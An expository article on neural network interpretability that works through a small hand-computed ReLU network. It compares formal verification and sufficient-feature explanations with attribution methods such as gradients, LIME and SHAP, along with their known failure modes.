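# Verified invariants and plausible narratives as explanations of neural networks

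## Two standards for explaining a network

A neural network is a mathematical function whose coefficients come from training on examples instead of from a programmer. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and its outputs are also numbers, such as scores for "dog" and "zebra". Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect the arithmetic in between, but in a large network that arithmetic involves billions of coefficients, and a person who reads it learns almost nothing about why the network labeled a particular photograph a dog. The field of interpretability tries to explain models in terms that humans can understand (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*).

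There are two standards for explaining a neural network. A verified invariant is a proven statement about a particular network, of the form "every input in this set gives an output with this property". A plausible narrative is an account of what the network does that has passed some tests and makes sense to its reader. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has tried, but the statement is usually narrow. A narrative can address questions people badly want answered, such as whether a chatbot had chosen a rhyme before it wrote the line, but it may be wrong in ways the tests did not catch.

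### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network takes in numbers called input features and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is on when its output is above zero and off when its output is zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

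The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Many classifiers also apply softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the logits alone determine the predicted class.

The following network, adapted from *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), has two input features (x1 and x2), two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and two logits. All its biases are zero.

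- First hidden layer: h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- Second hidden layer: g1 = max(0, 0.5h1 − 0.2h2) and g2 = max(0, −0.5h1 + 0.1h2)
- Logits: y1 = g1 − g2 and y2 = g2 − g1

The network predicts class 1 when the margin, y1 − y2, is positive. The domain, the set of inputs over which an explanation is supposed to hold, is the rectangle where x1 runs from −0.9 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1.

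For the input (0.5, −1), the first layer gives h1 = max(0, 1.5) = 1.5 and h2 = max(0, −0.5) = 0. The second layer gives g1 = max(0, 0.75) = 0.75 and g2 = max(0, −0.75) = 0. The logits are therefore 0.75 and −0.75, so the margin is 1.5 and the network predicts class 1.

### Plausible and faithful

A natural answer to why class 1 won is that x1 was larger than x2. The wiring seems to support this, since h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and feeds into g1 with a positive weight. The candidate explanation is therefore that class 1 wins whenever x1 is larger than x2. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that somebody looks for it after the network is finished. Madsen and colleagues report that industry mostly relies on post-hoc explanations, because companies use ready-made, general-purpose networks and think about interpretability later.

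In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its justifications will be plausible because it was trained to sound right, but nothing ties them to how the other model made its decisions. They also imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

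Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people to rate explanations can only measure plausibility, because raters who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve users' decisions does not show how the model works either. They describe an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with what the model used.

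Recent evidence supports this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations of its own wrong answers persuasive. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop models from relying on misleading shortcuts in their data. Two of the methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their faithfulness. A third made the model more robust to a change in the shortcut but made its explanations less faithful.

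Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which inputs it must match the network on, as the candidate rule for the small network shows. The rule agrees with the network at (0.5, −1), at (0, −0.5), where the margin is 0.5, and at (1, 0), where the margin is 0.6. At (1, 0.8), x1 is still the larger feature, but h1 is only 0.2 while h2 is 1.8. That gives g1 = 0 and g2 = 0.08, for a margin of −0.16, so the network outputs class 2. The rule fails throughout a wedge of the domain where both features are fairly large and close together. This wedge takes up about 14% of the area in which x1 exceeds x2, so if five inputs were drawn at random from that area, the rule would match the network on all five about 46% of the time.

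The rule is faithful if "faithful" means agreeing with the network at one chosen input. It has a fair chance of looking faithful on a small sample, but it is false as a statement about every input in the domain. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) raises the same worry about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly produce a given behaviour. A circuit may match the full network at any finite number of points and stop matching after a small change to the input.

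Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. They prefer graded measures of faithfulness, including measures for one region of the input space or a single input. This is a good argument against any explanation meant to summarise a whole computation. It is weaker against a narrow statement such as "the network predicts class 1 everywhere in this rectangle", which can leave out nearly everything about the network and still be exactly true.

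### Between a good story and a proof

Some explanations that fall short of proof can still be tested. Researchers test attribution scores, which measure how much each input feature contributed to an output, by erasing the features with the highest scores and checking that the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal components, has more tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, covers whether the identified components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, how much of the behaviour they account for, and whether the finding holds when the random seed changes or the input is reworded. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats many heat maps and visualisations more as descriptive aids than as testable claims. It ranks causal and mechanistic work higher, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately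 falsifiable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method in the middle of this range. The method uses two modified copies of a language model. The first turns the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers outputs partway through a computation, into a few lines of English. The second tries to rebuild the activations from the English alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations closely match the originals, and the trained systems recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

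The explanations are readable, and the evidence for them goes beyond converting them back into activations. In one case, an explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, at the end of a couplet's first line, already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse instead, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the explanations also contain inventions. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), recommends reading the explanations for their themes and checking them by other methods.

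*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the round trip itself, because a sentence can carry enough information to pick out an activation while being wrong about what that activation does. Šekrst and Geld consider intervention, changing an internal state and watching the output, a better test because its result does not depend on the explanation. They add that a successful edit shows that the state affects the output, but not whether the state is a plan, a belief or something with no everyday name. Their objection seems right about the reconstruction score. The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence, though it concerns one couplet and worked half the time.

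The same statement can also move along the range as the evidence for it changes. Gopinath and colleagues use machine learning to find rules about which neurons are on or off when the network predicts a certain class. Each rule starts as a pattern in data. They can then try to prove it for all inputs or, if a proof would take too much computation, test it on held-out examples, which gives only some confidence that it holds.

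### What an invariant states

Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write f for the network, pre for a condition on its input and post for a condition on its output. An invariance property is the statement

for all x and y: if pre(x) and y = f(x), then post(y).

The condition on the input is called the precondition, and the condition on the output is called the postcondition. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition, is enough to refute the property. For example, "Class 1 wins on the whole domain" is false for the small network because (1, 0.8) lies in the domain and class 1 does not win there.

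*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) collects properties that people might want networks to have in practice. If a network labels a certain image a dog, it should give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another network helps aircraft avoid collisions. It scores each manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. When another aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the aircraft being advised is fast, the score for doing nothing should stay below 1,500.

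The book has no property for "recognises dogs correctly", since nobody can define that task mathematically. Engineers have to specify particular things that should always or never happen, and Albarghouthi thinks that asking the right questions is harder than verifying the answers. Properties of this form also constrain only the network's inputs and outputs, so the dog property would hold just as well for a network that recognised dogs by the grass behind them. Still, the precondition does give a kind of reason for the output, which Gopinath and colleagues call a formal explanation, because any input that satisfies the precondition must produce that result.

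### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a property. In the annual competition for these tools, each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The tool can return "holds", return "violated" with a counterexample, or fail to reach a conclusion in time. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because a verifier is of little use if its proofs are unreliable. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

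Most of the work consists of computing bounds. Suppose the precondition is that x1 lies between 0.3 and 1 and x2 between −1 and 0, a rectangle that contains the input (0.5, −1), and the postcondition is that class 1 wins. The simplest method pushes these ranges through the network one layer at a time:

1. x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 2, so h1 does too. x1 + x2 lies between −0.7 and 1, so h2 lies between 0 and 1.
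2. The sum inside g2 is at most −0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.05. So g2 is off for every input in the rectangle, and the margin is simply 2 × g1.
3. The sum inside g1 is at least 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.05. So g1 might be zero, and the margin is somewhere between 0 and 2.

The postcondition requires a margin above zero, and these bounds fall just short of proving it. They are correct but too loose, because Step 3 combines the smallest value of h1 with the largest value of h2. No single input produces both, since h1 is smallest only when x1 = 0.3 and h2 is largest only when x1 = 1.

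The verifier solves this by splitting the problem into two cases, based on whether h2 is on or off, because h2 is the only unit in the first layer whose sum can have either sign. If h2 is off, the sum inside g1 is 0.5h1, which is at least 0.15, so the margin is at least 0.3. If h2 is on, it equals x1 + x2, and the sum inside g1 simplifies to 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which is at least 0.09, so the margin is at least 0.18. Class 1 wins in both cases, and together they cover every point in the rectangle, so the property is proved.

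Practical verifiers start from tighter bounds than these. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual technique, which encloses the bent graph of an undecided ReLU between two straight lines to track how its output depends on the input. Here the upper line gives h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 0.7)/1.7. With that inequality, the margin is at least 0.06, so the split is unnecessary. In larger networks some gap usually remains, and the verifier alternates between bounding and splitting, which is called branch and bound. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors.

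In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) note that a network with N ReLU neurons has up to 2^N on/off patterns, so in the worst case the effort of verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Depending on which neuron is split first, the split may settle many other neurons at once or none. Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose which neuron to split, and it cut the average solving time by 6 to 56% on collision-avoidance networks.

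Rounding is a smaller complication. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues found that whether inputs very close to the boundary of a property count as counterexamples can depend on numerical details of the software. Some tools account for this. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic in the report on the previous year's competition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Rounding has no practical importance for a margin of 0.18 in a network with four hidden neurons, but a proof that leaves a margin of a billionth may not hold for the network as it runs.

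## Scores that credit input features

The proof that class 1 wins throughout a rectangle does not show how much x1 and x2 each contributed to the win at (0.5, −1). People affected by a prediction often want to know this, for example which of their details counted against a loan application. Attribution methods give them one number per input feature. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution in a recent project, and together they named 16 techniques.

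### Three ways to compute a score

The gradient of an output is the list of its slopes, one per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature rises slightly and the others stay put. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

score of feature i = xi × ∂f/∂xi

Here f is the output being explained, which is the margin for the small network. At (0.5, −1) the neurons h2 and g2 are off, so the margin is 2 × 0.5 × h1, or x1 − x2. Its slope is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The scores are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for x1 and −1 × −1 = 1.0 for x2.

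LIME needs no access to the slopes. It draws random inputs z near the one in question, runs the network on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a version that fits the sum by regularised least squares. With two features, it chooses b, w1 and w2 to minimise

average of (f(z) − b − w1z1 − w2z2)² + λ(w1² + w2²)

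The weights w1 and w2 are the scores, and the λ term keeps them small. Every input within about 0.35 of (0.5, −1) lies on the piece of the network where the margin is x1 − x2. If all the samples come from within that distance and λ is zero, LIME gives scores of 1 and −1. If the samples come from further away, h2 is on for some of them, and the weights become a compromise between different pieces of the network.

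Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. In this setting the members are features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are "present". With n features, the score of feature i is

φi = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

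The factorial weight is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change in output from adding feature i, taken over all orderings.

The formula does not specify what replaces an absent feature. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline input. With the baseline (0, 0), the small network's margin is 0 when both features are absent, 0.3 for x1 alone, 1.0 for x2 alone and 1.5 for both. Adding x1 first raises the margin by 0.3, and adding it second raises the margin by 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, so its score is the average, 0.4. For x2 the two changes are 1.0 and 1.2, so its score is 1.1.

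SHAP, the software that made these scores popular, averages over many baseline inputs taken from the data. It also has to sample sets of features, because n features form 2^n sets. For tables with few features, Bilodeau and colleagues used 100 training examples and 500 samples of feature sets. For images, they used the software's recommended approach of blocking out groups of pixels.

### What the scores guarantee

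The two Shapley scores add up to 1.5, the margin at the input minus the margin at the baseline. Shapley scores add up to this difference for every model and every input. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) lists this among a few properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The gradient-times-input scores also add up to 1.5 here, but only because the small network has no biases.

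That guarantee covers the total of the scores but not how the network behaves at any other input, and even the sign of a score can mislead. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), with the same network and input, the margins are 0.6 with both features absent, 0.3 with only x1 present, 2.0 with only x2 present and 1.5 with both. The scores become −0.4 for x1 and 1.3 for x2, which add up to 0.9 as they should. The score of x1 turned negative because its value of 0.5 is lower than the new baseline value of 1, whereas it was higher than the old one. A reader who took −0.4 to mean that raising x1 would lower the margin for class 1 would be wrong, since the slope there is still 1.

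In practice, randomness also makes the scores vary. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that Shapley values are unique for a fixed model, input and value function v. But SHAP samples both the feature sets and the baseline inputs, and training is also partly random, so the same person can get several explanations for one decision.

### How people judge the scores

Users have no known correct scores to compare against, so they rely on indirect checks. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35% used quantitative metrics, and almost a quarter either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. In the same survey, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for them.

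Comparison with expert knowledge measures plausibility. For images, this usually means checking whether the bright pixels in a heat map fall on the object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how little this proves by comparing such maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An observer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the bird's outline convincing even if the network had no part in producing it.

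Deletion tests erase the highest-scoring features and measure how the network's output changes. In the small network, setting x2 to zero lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.3, and setting x1 to zero lowers it only to 1.0, so x2 also counts for more by this test. But the result depends on the replacement value. Class 1 still wins when either feature is set to zero, whereas setting x2 to 1 gives a margin of −0.3, so class 2 wins. The Shapley baseline has the same weakness, because in both cases someone has to decide what "absent" means.

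Agreement and disagreement between methods are both weaker evidence than they seem. At the input (1, 0.5), both second-layer neurons are off and stay off under any small change to the input. The slopes are therefore zero, and gradient times input gives both features a score of 0. Shapley values with the baseline (0, 0) give 0.35 and −0.35. Both calculations are correct, but the slopes describe the effect of a small change, while the Shapley values divide the difference in output between (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) among the features.

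Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, turn this observation into a framework by asking what a score of zero would mean for each method. It could mean that a feature has zero slope at one point, makes no difference anywhere in a neighbourhood, or makes no difference on the whole input space. It could also mean that the feature is statistically independent of the outcome, is unnecessary for accurate prediction, or has no causal effect. These conditions coincide in simple settings but differ when features depend on each other or interact. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should not benchmark two methods against each other unless both target the same kind of irrelevance. This would rule out many casual comparisons between SHAP and gradients.

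### Scores that survive the destruction of the network

Adebayo and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. If a heat map reflects what a network learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They took Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back toward the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals, using two measures of image similarity and rank correlations between pixel scores. They repeated the experiment on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

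Plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through each ReLU, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was destroyed. So did guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

The result for gradient times input and integrated gradients was less clear-cut. (Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's distance from a baseline by its average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input.) Randomizing the top layers scrambled the positive and negative scores almost immediately, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero. But when the comparison ignored signs, much of the similarity remained, and the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages. This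 happens because the slopes are multiplied by the input. A black pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever its slope, so the picture remains visible even when the slopes are noise.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95% training accuracy. These networks had memorised their examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and maps from the two input-multiplying methods showed the digit's shape clearly enough that an analyst might accept them.

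*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. The paper instead uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On those images, guided backpropagation highlights the right object and its maps differ visibly from a random network's, so it passes the test. This is a fair correction to the verdict on guided backpropagation, but it does less to support the maps people were already using, because users apply these methods to ordinary photographs. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, the methods that failed the original tests had performed very well on other metrics, so those metrics had missed the problem.

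Passing a weight-randomization test is only weak evidence that a method's scores are correct. Replacing the trained weights with random ones is an extreme change, and a method can respond to it while still giving wrong scores for the trained network.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues asked what a user can infer from a score about the network's behaviour near the input. They concentrated on two practical questions. The first, recourse, is whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result. The second is whether the output responds at all to a spurious feature, one it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

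They treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user sees the score and decides between two hypotheses about the network, for example "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst network that fits the hypothesis. A person who ignores the score and flips a coin gets a specificity of exactly 1 − sensitivity. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and for any way of turning its scores into a decision,

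specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a baseline that extends outside the neighbourhood in question and a class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent.

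The proof is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness, the additive property that makes the scores attractive, then forces the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline, so the score depends on how f behaves far from x. If a function rises near x, changing it only elsewhere can move its average, and hence the score at x, to any value. The same is true of a function that falls near x. Both can receive a score of exactly 1, so one cannot tell from the score whether the function rises or falls near x. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many features, through models that depend on only one of them.

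This result covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that trained networks often do no better. First, they considered simple models of the form ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25 to 50% of these models. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the network responded, and checked whether the scores predicted the response.

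SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance. The image result seems less damaging than the tabular one for methods that score regions, because the experiment tested single pixels, while SHAP computed its scores by blocking out groups of them. The tabular experiments are closer to how people use SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem implies that a score near zero does not support that conclusion without further assumptions.

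*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for much simpler functions. One group of correlated features is enough to make a standard additive score for each feature fail. The paper also gives a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

The theorem has a practical counterpart. If the question is whether the output reacts to a feature, the user can change the feature and run the network. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of size ε within a distance δ. With n random trials, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least

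1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, in one realistic setting, about 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity for ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for testing a suspicion about a few specific features but not for searching a whole image.

### Credit for irrelevant features

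Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction.

A later paper from the same group, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, has an example small enough to check by hand. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of x2. If x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 is 0 and 1.5 when x2 is 1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it, so x2 is irrelevant. To compute the Shapley values, average over the possible values of whatever is absent:

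- with both features absent, the average output is 0.75
- with x1 present it is 1
- with x2 present it is 1.25
- with both present it is 1

So x1 adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, and its score is 0. The feature x2 makes no difference, but it gets all the credit because its score is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25.

Huang and Marques-Silva measured how common this is by checking all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features at every input.

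| Problem at one or more inputs | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% |
| A relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% |

The percentages overstate how often a user would meet the more serious problems, since a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is affected. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones for functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objections that the examples are toys and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. The 2026 paper adds examples with continuous inputs and outputs, including a function without jumps or arbitrarily steep slopes, so the problem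 is not limited to truth tables.

Separately, the SHAP software put features in the same order as their exact Shapley values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs to small models whose exact values can be computed.

How serious the main objection is depends on what the reader takes a score to mean. The small network illustrates this. At (0.5, −1), holding x2 at −1 keeps the margin at 0.1 or more for every x1 in the domain, so the network always predicts class 1 and x1 is irrelevant to the class. Yet the Shapley value of x1 is 0.4. That is a reasonable score for the margin, which falls from 1.5 to 0.1 as x1 falls to −0.9, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the network chose class 1. The same defence does not work for the two-feature example, where the output itself stays at 1 when x1 = 1, whatever the value of x2. The score of x2 there comes entirely from inputs with x1 = 0, which a user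 asking about (1, 1) probably did not have in mind.

Redundant features cause a related problem. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that exact Shapley values violate a consistency condition for features that largely duplicate each other. Suppose the data for the small network contain a third feature, an exact copy of x2 that the network never reads. If the value function fills in a missing x2 from its copy, the copy scores 0.53, more than x1's 0.43.

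### Repairing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva initially doubted that a corrected definition would be practical. A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the problem to the value function and kept Shapley's formula. Their main proposal sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature's score is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

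For the small network's class at (0.5, −1), x2 alone is sufficient and x1 alone is not, so the corrected scores are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2. If the requirement is instead that the margin stay within 0.5 of its current value, neither feature alone is sufficient and each scores 0.5. The corrected scores always add up to 1 and no longer measure contributions to the margin. They are better suited to showing which features secured the decision than to showing how strong it was.

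The corrected scores also take a lot of computation, because each v(S) now requires determining whether a set is sufficient. They are hard to compute even for some families of models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. *The Explanation Game* (2025) covers how to implement them, and the 2026 paper by Létoffé and colleagues reports tests of a tool called nuSHAP. For complex models, nuSHAP saves time by checking sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. On handwritten digits it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. But a set that is sufficient on the sample may not be sufficient elsewhere in the domain, so the corrected score is no longer linked to a proof for complex models, where people most want one.

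Létoffé and colleagues ran both tools on the same samples and compared the five features each ranked highest, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. Average similarity ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on the digits. They conclude that the two rankings have essentially no correlation, which fits most of the larger datasets but not the iris flowers. The hand-made examples could not establish that the choice of value function changes the ranking on real data. This comparison does, though it leaves open which ranking helps a user more.

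### The case for approximate explanations

Many users are satisfied with explanations that have none of these guarantees. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44% of respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 32% said moderately. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers note that much of the benefit came from informal, ad hoc use.

*Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, defends explanations of models on philosophical grounds. Human experts often make good decisions but explain them badly. Studies find that their attention diverges from the reasons they report, yet people trust them because of their record. Oh argues that explanations of a model can earn trust in a similar way. They need only "bounded factivity", Oh's term for truth within limits that have been openly stated and tested.

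The comparison with experts is not very convincing. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust her next diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that she is right about how she reached it. The second half of the argument is stronger, because it requires explanations to be tested by experiment. In Oh's medical example, researchers use attribution scores to find biological mechanisms that might cause a disease, then check them against other evidence. Madsen and colleagues describe the same pattern in drug discovery, where researchers use scores to find stretches of a genetic sequence that may be responsible for making a protein, and a laboratory experiment then determines whether they are. A wrong score in that setting wastes an experiment, whereas a rejected loan applicant who follows a wrong score has no comparable way to check it.

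Oh also excludes from the defence any explanation that does no better than random attribution, and cites Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that this is true of some popular methods. Whether the defence covers SHAP therefore depends on the task. SHAP may do better than random choice at picking which features to investigate first. Using it to tell an applicant which way to move a feature would require evidence from that model and that kind of input, and anyone able to gather such evidence could usually change the feature and look at the output directly.

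## Feature sets proved sufficient for a prediction

The corrected Shapley values of Létoffé and colleagues depend on knowing whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. Such a set is itself an explanation. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kilograms, sneezes and has a headache. If the network predicts flu for every patient who sneezes and has a headache, whatever their age and weight, those two symptoms are sufficient and the explanation can leave out the rest.

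### Sufficient, minimal and smallest sets

Let v be the input, c the class that the network predicts for it, and D the domain. A set S of features is sufficient if

for all x in D: if xi = vi for every i in S, then the network predicts c for x.

The sufficiency of S is an invariance property. The precondition is that x lies in the domain and agrees with v on the features in S, and the postcondition is that the network predicts class c, so a verifier can try to prove it. Much of the literature calls a sufficient feature set an abductive explanation.

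For the input (0.5, −1) to the small network, x2 alone is sufficient for class 1. With x2 held at −1, the margin is x1 + 1, which is at least 0.1 because x1 never falls below −0.9. x1 alone is not sufficient, since the network predicts class 2 if x2 rises to 1.

The sufficient set leaves out x1, despite its nonzero attribution scores, because x1 changes the margin but not the winning class. A stricter postcondition, such as a margin of at least 1, would require including x1. A wider domain that lets x1 fall to −1 would also require it, because the margin would then reach zero.

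The set of all features is always sufficient, since fixing everything leaves only the original input, but it explains nothing. A useful set is minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient set. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a house, and also anyone who has both a job and a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, the job and the guarantor form a minimal set, because neither is enough alone, but the house by itself is a smaller one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that has three numerical features.

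Finding a smallest set usually takes too much computation, because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Most tools therefore find a minimal set instead. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that finding a smallest set is tractable for additive models, which sum separate functions of small groups of features, if the groups are few and overlap little.

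### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal set is the deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at its present value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary along with any features freed earlier.
3. Ask a verifier whether the prediction still holds for every input this allows.
4. If it does, leave the feature free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation.
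5. Go on to the next feature, until each has had one turn.

For the small network at (0.5, −1), suppose the algorithm frees x1 first. The margin cannot fall below 0.1 while x2 is fixed, so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well allows any input in the domain, including the counterexample (1, 0.8). The algorithm therefore fixes x2 again and returns it as the explanation.

Testing each feature once is enough because freeing more features never removes a counterexample. If freeing a feature lets the prediction change early in the run, it would also do so later, when more features are free. Explaining a prediction for a 784-pixel image therefore takes 784 queries, each of which can be a hard verification problem.

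Chinneck and Dravnieks published a version of the algorithm in 1991 for finding minimal sets of conflicting constraints in linear programs. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva brought abductive explanations to neural networks in 2019, using networks that had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished two handwritten digits.

If the verifier is sound, the final set is sufficient, and if it is also complete, the set is minimal. When an incomplete verifier reaches no conclusion about a feature, the algorithm can keep that feature. The set may then be larger than necessary, but it is still sufficient.

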